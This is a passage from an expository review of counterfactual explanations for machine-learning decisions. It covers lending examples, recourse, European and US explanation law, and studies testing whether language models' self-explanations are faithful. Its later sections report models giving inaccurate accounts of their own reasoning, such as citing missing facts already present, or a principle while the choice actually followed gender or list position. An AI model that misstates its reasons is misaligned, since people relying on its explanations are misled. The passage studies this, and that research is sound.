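A model can also give an unexpected output for an ordinary-looking input. Suppose the first lender switches to a trained model that approves debts below 10,000. Through an accident of training, it also approves debts between 17,000 and 18,000, a range where it had no past cases. The closest approved input for the applicant with a debt of 20,000 now has a debt of just under 18,000. Someone who learned this would assume that a debt of 15,000 was even better, but the model would reject it.

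Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, developed a test for such isolated pockets. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path with no change in output connects it to a real, correctly classified training case. A debt of 17,500 fails this test because every path from there to the approved cases with low debts passes through refusals.

In practice, the test replaces the path with a chain of short steps. It finds the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome and samples many random inputs within that distance. It keeps those that get the other outcome, groups the ones that lie close together, and checks whether each group connects to a real case, extending the search outwards if necessary. Laugel and colleagues first counted how many test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They then ran three explanation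 methods on the cases where these made up at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals.

| Dataset and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Explanations that were justified in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
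| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

Pockets are evidently common, but a pocket near the input does not mean a search will end in it. On the reoffending data, where pockets were most common, at most 6 per cent of the explanations in high-risk cases were unjustified. The iris results are worse, but that dataset has only 150 flowers.

An input can also pass the test without being realistic. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which decides by a weighted sum, has no unjustified counterfactuals by design. Each outcome occupies a single connected region, so even an applicant aged 300 would pass. An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which does approve the applicant at a debt of 17,500, but it is a mistake to assume that the approval reflects something the model learned from approved applicants.

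### Plausible inputs and faithful explanations

One way to avoid strange inputs is to search only among those that a separate generative model can produce. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues question whether the results still describe the classifier in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023). They used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven for the same classifier. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the nine, a second method returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which uses a generative model, returned a more convincing seven. The classifier was very confident that each was a seven, so validity cannot determine which image best represents what it treats as a seven. The realistic strokes in the third image may come from the generative model.

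Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real distribution of inputs with the desired outcome, and faithful if it fits the distribution the classifier has learned for that outcome. To estimate the learned distribution, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the classifier's score for the outcome, adding some noise at each step. They measure unfaithfulness as the average distance from the counterfactual to the resulting samples, and implausibility as its average distance to real cases with the desired outcome.

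Their method, ECCCo, needs no separate generative model. It minimises

loss(x′, Q) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) − λ₂ · s_Q(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms penalise missing the outcome Q and moving far from the actual input, as in Wachter's method. The third rewards a high score for Q, which moves x′ towards inputs that the classifier treats as typical of Q. The last penalises uncertainty. It grows with the number of outcomes that the classifier can't reasonably rule out for x′, as determined using held-out data.

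The table gives results for two classifiers on Californian housing data. One combines several ordinary networks, and the other combines networks that also learned to generate typical inputs for each outcome. Lower numbers are better.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
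| Networks that also learned to generate inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's inputs were the most faithful by this measure and the least plausible. With the other networks, ECCCo's inputs were much more plausible, and REVISE's were just as faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals only when the classifier has learned a plausible picture of the data. This is useful because a method that always produced realistic inputs would hide any implausible patterns the classifier had learned.

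The comparison favours ECCCo somewhat, because its objective rewards high scores for Q and the measure of unfaithfulness uses samples chosen for high scores. The measure also depends on a single score so, like an attribution of a single score, it could give different results for two classifiers that behave identically, even with the same counterfactual. This problem is less serious for networks that also learned to generate inputs, because their training gives the level of the scores a meaning.

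Faithfulness in this sense also differs from accuracy about how the model reached its decision. A classifier might distinguish nines from sevens by a single stroke and have learned little else about sevens. An image from REVISE that changes that stroke and several others would still contain the right explanation. One could find it by undoing the changes in different combinations, the same test that shows the change in account age was unnecessary.

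### Retraining and small changes of input

*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) distinguishes robustness to changes in the model, in the input being explained, and in the counterfactual itself. Most research concerns changes in the model, according to the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024). Designers have usually tested their methods on the kind of change they had in mind, so Kostrzewa and Zięba tested eight methods on the same eight kinds of change. These included new training data, mislabelled cases, different network sizes and small random changes to the network's weights.

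Averaged over all eight kinds of change, between 52 and 68 per cent of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid, depending on the dataset. APΔS, which gives a probabilistic guarantee against small changes to the weights, kept 94 per cent valid under such changes on the cancer data, but only 11 per cent when the networks were retrained from new random weights, which the guarantee doesn't cover. RobX, which moves the changed input towards a real case where the model's output is stable, kept at least 99.4 per cent valid under every kind of change.

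RobX's counterfactuals generally involve larger changes. On a home-equity credit dataset, they were more than twice as far from the actual input as those from Wachter's method (0.959 against 0.435). Robustness does not always require a larger change, since 94.7 per cent of APΔS's counterfactuals on the same dataset remained valid at a distance of only 0.363. But a method that gains robustness by going well past the boundary overstates the change needed for a different outcome. In the original lending model, a counterfactual debt of 5,000 would remain valid through more retraining than one of 9,900, but it would mislead the applicant about how far she was from approval.

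Whether a counterfactual should survive retraining depends on its purpose. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) answers the objection that explanations ought to change when the model does by saying that they should survive minor retraining but perhaps not drastic changes. Someone planning to apply again has good reason to want a counterfactual that survives minor retraining. But an explanation of last month's refusal is about the model that made it, so later retraining cannot make the explanation false.

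A small change in input can also change the explanation. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) suggests that one might want similar applicants to receive similar explanations. Under the rule that income or savings must reach 30,000, an applicant with an income of 21,000 and savings of 20,000 is closest to approval through income, while one with the figures reversed is closest through savings. The two are nearly identical but get entirely different explanations, although the rule is simple and the search has made no mistake. This happens because each explanation reports only the nearest input that would be approved.

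### What several changed inputs add

A single valid counterfactual shows that every set of features whose original values ruled out Q includes at least one that changed. This is a fact about the model at one point. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to generalise from such explanations to other cases, which can make them overconfident.

Several counterfactuals together can show something that no single one does. The applicant with an income and savings of 20,000 each would have been approved if either amount had been high enough, so any set of features that guaranteed her refusal must include both her low income and her low savings. These two features may still not have been enough to guarantee it, because the lender might also approve anyone with a guarantor. To rule that out, she would need to know that the list of minimal changes was complete.

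Changed inputs that do not alter the outcome are also useful, although counterfactual methods normally discard them. For the model with the accidental pocket, an applicant who knows only that it approves a debt of 17,500 will expect it to approve any smaller debt. If the lender adds that the model refuses 15,000 and approves 9,000, she can see that a smaller debt is not always better.

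## When a counterfactual is read as advice

An applicant who learns that the model would have approved her with a debt of 9,000 will probably try to pay off some of what she owes. She wants recourse, meaning actions by which she could obtain a better decision. But "with less debt you would have been approved" can make three different claims:

1. The model approves an input with the lower debt when every other feature stays the same.
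2. The applicant is able to lower her debt that far.
3. If she does so and applies again, the model will approve her.

The lender can check the claim about the model by running it, but that doesn't show what the applicant can afford or what else will have changed by the time she reapplies. Suppose she needs two years to bring her debt down from 20,000 to 9,000. Her account is then five years old and she has been in her job for three years, so the original lending model gives 11.8 points for refusal, 13.3 for referral and 12.1 for approval, and her application goes to an officer. The lender's statement was true and she did what it seemed to recommend, but two more years in the job raised the score for referral. By then she would have needed a debt below 5,000 for approval.

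### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan model that adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and approves a total of at least 225,000. Someone who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank scores 200,000. If only one feature changes, this person needs a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a pay rise of 10,000 also raises the balance by 3,000. The higher salary adds 10,000 to the score and the higher balance adds 15,000, which is exactly enough.

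| Action | Score if nothing else changes | Balance that follows | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise salary to 100,000 | 225,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 |
| Raise balance to 30,000 | 225,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise salary to 85,000 | 210,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Anyone who took the salary of 100,000 as advice would seek a pay rise two and a half times as large as necessary. The model would reject an input that changed only the salary to 85,000, but it would approve a person who actually got that salary. So a changed input can be invalid as a counterfactual explanation and still point to an action that works.

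The opposite error is also possible. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants a better rice harvest and can choose only where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a higher field while holding everything else fixed, including the temperature. But if the air gets 1°C colder with each extra 100 metres of altitude, the predicted harvest may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the promised input only if the features a person changes have no effect on other features. Otherwise the person must also hold those other features still, for instance by building a heated greenhouse on the higher field. Their own method searches over actions instead of inputs. For each possible action, it works out the consequences with a structural causal model of the person's circumstances, runs the classifier on the result,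 and keeps the cheapest action that succeeds. A feature that the person doesn't act on gets the value

new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes)

where f is the equation that links the feature to its causes. In the example, the new balance is 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000. This input is further from the original than one with a balance of 30,000 and the old salary, but by the paper's measure it costs about half as much to reach, because the extra savings follow from the pay rise without separate effort.

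The method also separates features that people can change directly from those they can change only indirectly. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise when they earn or save more. A search that bans changes to such features would leave out this indirect effect, and one that allows them might recommend "raise your credit score" without giving any way to do it.

On German credit data, the causal method found a quicker route for a 32-year-old man whom the classifier rated as risky. In the nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. The causal method instead recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 people, advice taken directly from counterfactual explanations required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal method's advice for one classifier and 65 per cent more for another.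 These figures assume that the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues fitted by linear regression, are correct. Under the same equations, their method can never require more effort than direct advice that works, so the comparison measures how much effort it saves and doesn't test whether the advice would succeed for real borrowers.

Even the salary example depends heavily on its equation, which does not include time. Someone who really saves 30 per cent of a 75,000 salary puts aside 22,500 a year and would reach a balance of 30,000 in less than three months without a pay rise.

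Wachter and colleagues said that their statements require no knowledge of causal relations, and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career to keep the result realistic. Karimi and colleagues conclude that existing methods should perhaps be called contrastive rather than counterfactual. Their objection to "counterfactual" is fair, since these methods don't compute what would have happened to the person. But "contrastive" would fit only the methods that compare the outcome with a particular foil, and many do not.

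### Assumptions about the person and the model

A lender that knew all the causal relations between the features in its model could still give bad advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four easily overlooked assumptions behind the expectation that counterfactual explanations will be useful. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean finding a better-paid job or waiting for a raise. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job resets that feature and may lead to another refusal. Waiting improves both features, so a smaller raise is enough. An applicant whose explanation mentions only income isn't warned against changing jobs.

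Another assumption is that the training data can show how changes in different features compare. $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in the job in one lender's data, and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same applicant. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for the applicant. If she could qualify with either a $5,000 raise or six more months in the job, and the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is the better option. If she needs the money now and has an offer of a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to mention.

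Lenders must also assume that the features matter only for this decision. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance has a good reason to ignore advice to stay in their current job. A higher income would benefit an applicant in ways unrelated to credit, so she might reasonably prefer to raise her income even if the distance measure ranks that option second.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and is monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the decision worse. Retraining the model can make the advice out of date, and Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. If the model is not monotonic, an applicant who goes beyond the recommended change can end up worse off. Barocas and colleagues imagine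 a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more.

Barocas and colleagues give an example of a third outcome involving interest rates. A careful borrower wants a loan only at a low rate. The lender tells her that a higher income would have qualified her for a loan, but not that this loan carries a high rate. She does not learn how to get the loan she wants, and may assume that no better rate exists. The lender has chosen the foil, and they warn that it could choose whichever rate earns it the most. A statement about "getting the loan" conceals a choice between two outcomes, as with referral in the lending model.

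To choose better advice for applicants, a lender would need to know about their health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices. The lender can avoid the intrusion by offering several routes and letting applicants choose, but each additional route reveals more of the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

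### A better decision and a better outcome

Advice can succeed by all these standards and still leave the applicant no more likely to repay. Suppose one applicant pays off 11,000 of debt, and another replaces the same amount with a loan from a relative, who doesn't report it to credit agencies. Both records now show a debt of 9,000, so the model approves both applicants. But only the first applicant's finances have improved.

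*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, a favourable decision from the model, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model is trying to predict. Models rely on many features that are associated with an outcome without causing it. For example, certain keywords in a CV may be more common among qualified applicants, but adding them doesn't make anyone better at the job. Advice aimed at acceptance can therefore teach people to game the model, even if it accounts for how features affect one another, as Karimi and colleagues' method does. ICR instead recommends actions that improve the outcome itself, and the paper shows how to design models that then accept people who have improved.

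For acceptance, the contrast is between approval and refusal, which are outputs of the model, whereas for improvement it is between repaying and defaulting, which are events in the world. A counterfactual shows only how changing the input would change the model's output, so it can't show whether the applicant would repay.

Advice that changes the model's prediction without making the applicant more likely to repay is unlikely to work for long. If enough applicants follow it, the feature they change stops predicting repayment, and the lender has reason to retrain the model. This is a practical reason to recommend changes that make repayment more likely, even if an applicant who asked only how to get the loan might find that advice paternalistic.

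### What European law requires

The proposal by Wachter and colleagues came out of a dispute about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret a law. Barocas and colleagues report that lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, and whether such a right would cover the model or the individual decision. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations could satisfy the GDPR without disclosing the model.

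In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month telephone contract. It recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result for the person. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which is different from helping them do better next time. Neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

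The judgment is more tentative about counterfactual explanations than the Court of Justice's press release. The press release says that describing the effect of a variation in the data "could in particular be appropriate", while the judgment says that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This could mean that a counterfactual explanation may be enough. A more cautious reading is that a counterfactual explanation has a suitable form but must still include the required content. The judgment also requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data were used. A statement about debt alone would not tell our applicant that the lender also used the age of her account and her time in the job.

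The judgment refers to "a different result" without specifying one. The customer presumably wanted the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet produced a credit assessment and the telephone operator refused the contract. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A change in the customer's data that slightly improved the score might therefore count as giving a different result, even if the operator still refused the contract. To compare the refusal with a contract, Dun & Bradstreet would also need to know what score the operator required.

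The case contains a second contrast, between two assessments of the same customer, which the usual kind of counterfactual explanation could not address. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. But according to the Austrian court, the actual profiling classed her as not creditworthy. The CJEU held that if the Austrian court established that the results differed, an explanation of the difference would count as meaningful information. This is Miller's "why P here but Q there?" applied to two calculations. If both used the same data, the explanation must lie in how they used it. Telling the customer that a different age or address would have led to a contract wouldn't explain why two assessments of her actual data differed.

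Companies cannot avoid the duty just by calling their model a trade secret. The CJEU requires them to give the allegedly protected information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This matters for counterfactual explanations, which appeal to companies partly because they reveal little about the model. A court with access to the model could check whether an explanation is valid and whether the company left out a more important reason.

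The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system" in reaching the decision, and of the decision's main elements.

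This wording specifies no foil, and a change to the applicant's data wouldn't explain the system's role. Suppose the lending model refers an application to an officer, who then refuses it. The lender can use the model to work out which changes would have made it approve, but the model alone can't show what the officer would have done. Knowing whether the officer would still have refused if the model had recommended approval would be more useful for explaining the system's role. This is also a counterfactual, but it changes the model's output rather than the applicant's data.

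It is uncertain whether a refused borrower can already use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on the dates alone Article 86 has applied since then. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the exceptions. For the uses Article 86 covers, those rules take effect on 2 December 2027, and the law firm COBALT includes creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system within the meaning of the Act until the classification rules apply.

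### Principal reasons in the United States

By contrast, US credit law, as Barocas and colleagues described it in 2019, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice with specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The lender must give the actual reasons and include every factor that was a principal reason. Acceptable reasons include "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice might not show whether a value was too high or too low.

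The official interpretation of the regulation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

Both compare the applicant with other people, so the averages serve as baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the reasons. Take the person with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, who gets 75,000 points for salary and 125,000 for the balance. Suppose the averages are as follows:

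| Comparison group | Average salary points | Average balance points | Applicant's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 105,000 | 120,000 | Salary, by 30,000 |
| All applicants | 80,000 | 160,000 | Balance, by 35,000 |

Comparing an applicant with people who only just passed takes approval as the foil. Comparing the applicant with all applicants sets no particular foil, because that group includes people the lender refused. Neither method fits every decision US credit laws cover. For example, someone who receives a loan at a subprime rate has already passed the minimum score and probably wants to know why the rate wasn't lower.

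The purpose of a counterfactual explanation is to find a change that would alter the decision. Some scholars have suggested that such explanations would satisfy the US requirement, but they would do so only if they happened to cite all the principal reasons. In the example, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that a balance of 30,000 would have been enough. But if the lender compared her with people who only just passed, her salary would be the principal reason, and the counterfactual wouldn't mention it.

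This omission can conceal discrimination. If a model counted an applicant's race heavily against her, a search restricted to features she could change would never return race. She might be told instead that she needed a slightly larger balance, and could conclude that she was refused for something under her control. Barocas and colleagues point out that the law requiring these notices is an anti-discrimination law. For that purpose, the features an applicant cannot change may be the most important ones to disclose, even though they are useless as advice.

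## Language models that explain themselves by counterfactuals

A lender that uses a language model could ask the model for a counterfactual instead of searching for a changed input. The model might reply that it would have approved the applicant if her debt had been 9,000 instead of 20,000. This self-generated counterfactual requires only one more prompt. Wachter's method runs the model on the inputs it considers, whereas a language model normally writes its reply without anyone running it on the edited application. The reply is therefore a prediction of what the model would do, and it can be wrong.

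The lender can test the prediction in three steps:

1. The model decides on the original application.
2. It writes an edited application that it would have decided differently.
3. The lender gives it the edited application in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one.

Without the fresh context, the earlier answer could influence the new one.

### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

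In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits are minimal as well as valid. An edit is minimal if no closer input gets the other output, which is very hard to check among all possible texts. They therefore chose three prediction tasks small enough to run a model on every possible input. In one, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education, and the 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible inputs. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, have four features each. All three tasks have only two outcomes, so the models did not have to guess which foil the questioner had in mind, something language models do less well than people.

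The study uses Gower's distance, which expresses each feature's change as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares. The two most distant inputs are therefore 1 apart. A valid edit x′ of an input x has an excess distance of

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x* is the closest input that gets the other output.

When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one. OpenAI's o3 did so every time, but its edits overshot by an average of 0.16 on the income task, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 was asked to edit a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the data, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is valid but gives almost no information about where the model's decision changes.

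When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how to measure distance, the models made the opposite mistake, and many of their edits were too small to work. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent, and o3's fell to about 40 per cent. Its valid edits now overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, but that leaves out the edits that failed, and a small edit is most likely to succeed when the input is already close to the boundary. No model found the closest valid input more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

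A minimal edit aims exactly at the model's boundary, so even a small error in estimating that boundary can make the edit fail. If a model's estimates were equally likely to be slightly too high or too low, about half its minimal edits would fail. On house prices, only 15 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's minimal edits were valid, so it must usually have underestimated the change it needed.

Random variation in the outputs could also make a good edit seem to fail. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about a self-explanation. But when Mayne and colleagues reran Llama 3.3 70B with 50 rewordings of the income prompt, 91 per cent of the failed edits failed again under every rewording. Arithmetic is not the main obstacle either, at least for the strongest models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given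 one, o3 chose correctly in all 1,000 trials.

The remaining possible cause is that models are poor at predicting their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the 30 reasoning texts that the researchers read, it compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer for the edited house. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it could not consult. Instructions to predict its own answer for each candidate edit raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

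All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But among these seven, neither the more capable models nor those that reason at length before answering did clearly better.

### Why larger models did better on text

Model size mattered a great deal in another study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged how one sentence relates to another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and classified the edited version. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each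 doubling in model size. The trend could not continue for long beyond this range, because the range already covers about six doublings and the share cannot exceed 100%.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The open models that Mayne and colleagues used have between 27 and 70 billion parameters. The largest is less than three times the size of the smallest, so a trend with size would be hard to see. The studies also measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived the edit, which was usually a lot, but they could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked, so a model could do well on their measures and still change more than it needed to.

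The tasks probably matter most. If a model replaces "terrible" with "great" in a film review, the edit will probably change any competent classifier's answer, including the model's own. Larger models may do better because they know more about film reviews, without knowing any more about themselves. General knowledge helps much less in working out whether a particular model starts predicting a high income at the age of 34 or 38. One could separate the two kinds of knowledge by running each model's edits on the other models. If the edits changed the other models' answers as often as the model's own, they would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

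Larger models also concentrated more of their edits on the words that human annotators had marked as justifying each answer, which fits this interpretation. But edits that match human reasons aren't always more accurate about the model. When prompted to identify the key evidence before editing, the models made smaller edits that matched the annotators' choices better but changed the models' answers less often.

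### Supplying the fact that a rejected candidate lacks

Language models also give contrastive explanations without editing the input. When asked why it chose one candidate rather than another, a model may reply that the rejected candidate's profile lacks some fact. Rastogi (2026) tests such replies in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* by adding the fact to the profile and asking again.

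In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was given short profiles of six films and asked which film's director died later. It chose one and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving a year of death, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length, about a season of Chilean football, did not change its choice. The year of death was wrong, but the test only requires the profile to contain what the model had said was missing.

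Rastogi also added each sentence separately to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. If the missing fact is a criterion the model applies to everyone, adding it should help that candidate too. The table compares the edits in pairs. Each entry gives the number of cases in which only the first edit moved the model's choice to the edited candidate, then the number in which only the second did. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correcting for twelve tests.

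| Edits compared | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the rejected candidate's profile | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the unmentioned candidate's profile | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact in the rejected or the unmentioned candidate's profile | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
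| Irrelevant sentence in the rejected or the unmentioned candidate's profile | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

The missing fact did better than the irrelevant sentence in all six comparisons, but only two of the differences are significant, and one of those depends on a single model. The effects are also small. The difference between 25 and 7 comes from about 380 cases, so supplying the fact moved the choice about 5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence.

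Rastogi's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile. With six candidates, models switched to the edited candidate much more often when it was the one they said they had rejected than when it was one they hadn't mentioned. A likely cause is that models name their second choice when asked what they ruled out. Before any edit, they gave the rejected candidate an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned one, so a smaller disturbance could have changed the decision. Rastogi tried to check this but had too few cases to settle it. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of these switches would have looked like evidence that the stated reason mattered.

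If the choice does not change, the stated reason may still be true, because the candidate may also have lacked something else, like the earlier applicant with no income, savings or guarantor. But in about 32 per cent of the rejections where a model named a specific missing fact, the statement was false because the profile already contained that fact.

The study has one author and tests six small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The added facts also differed from the irrelevant sentences in more than relevance. For example, they fitted the profiles more naturally. When Rastogi compared only the pairs of sentences closest in fluency, the effect at the rejected candidate was no longer significant.

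### Predicting a model from its explanation

Many explanations propose no edit and name no missing fact, but researchers can still test their simulatability, or whether they help people predict a model's output. Yin and Neubig did this for next-word predictions. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced a version of the test for language models' own explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* A person reads a model's answer to one question and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. The prediction should be easier if the explanation describes how the model decides. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the related questions, and found that people's predictions were often wrong.

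The choice of follow-up question affects the result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this mainly tests what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation did not need to include.

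They used real records instead, such as those of heart patients, and paired each with another that differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted how 18 others would classify the second record, with and without the explanation of the first classification. The study reports the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

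For instance, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Other researchers have used different follow-ups. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, altered yes-or-no questions in several ways, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds". In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), they asked another question about the same passage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users, and edited the prompts to find its causes.

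| Study | Who made the predictions | Change in accuracy with the model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, similar records | Five language models | 4 to 11 points higher |
| Hong and Roth, altered questions | A weaker language model | About 30 points higher |
| | A stronger language model | About 15 points higher |
| | 28 people | 2 points higher |
| Hong and Roth, questions on one passage | A language model, given an explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points higher |
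| | The same, given step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points higher |
| Karvonen and colleagues, edited prompts | Five language models | No improvement |

The strength of the predictor accounts for part of the disagreement. A strong predictor is often right without an explanation and has less to gain from one. In Hong and Roth's study of altered questions, people gained least, going from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent correct, although their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, even though guessing would often produce a match. A gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence of a gain for people.

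An explanation can also help a predictor by supplying information about the subject instead of the model. In the study of passages, one follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The step-by-step reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office, which makes it easy to predict that the model will decline to answer. Hong and Roth tested for this by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two models, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Giving the predictor the most influential sentence of the passage, as identified by feature attribution, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, more than explanations written after the answer did, while single influential words barely helped.

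Karvonen and colleagues set a harder task, because they selected behaviour that a reader would not expect. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function that multiplies a random number by one value and adds another. The code called these values "max" and "min", and Gemma wrongly described them as the limits of the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. A person reading Gemma's explanation would have had little reason to suspect that the names led to the mistake.

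A model's stated reason for a choice can be plausible but omit what made the difference. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning cited the show's success. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's success might explain why the model considered it suitable, but not why the model chose it over the others so consistently.

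Even in the study with the most favourable conclusion, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the follow-up wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Bias of this kind was not the main source of misleading explanations, however. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race.

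### Whether a model has special access to itself

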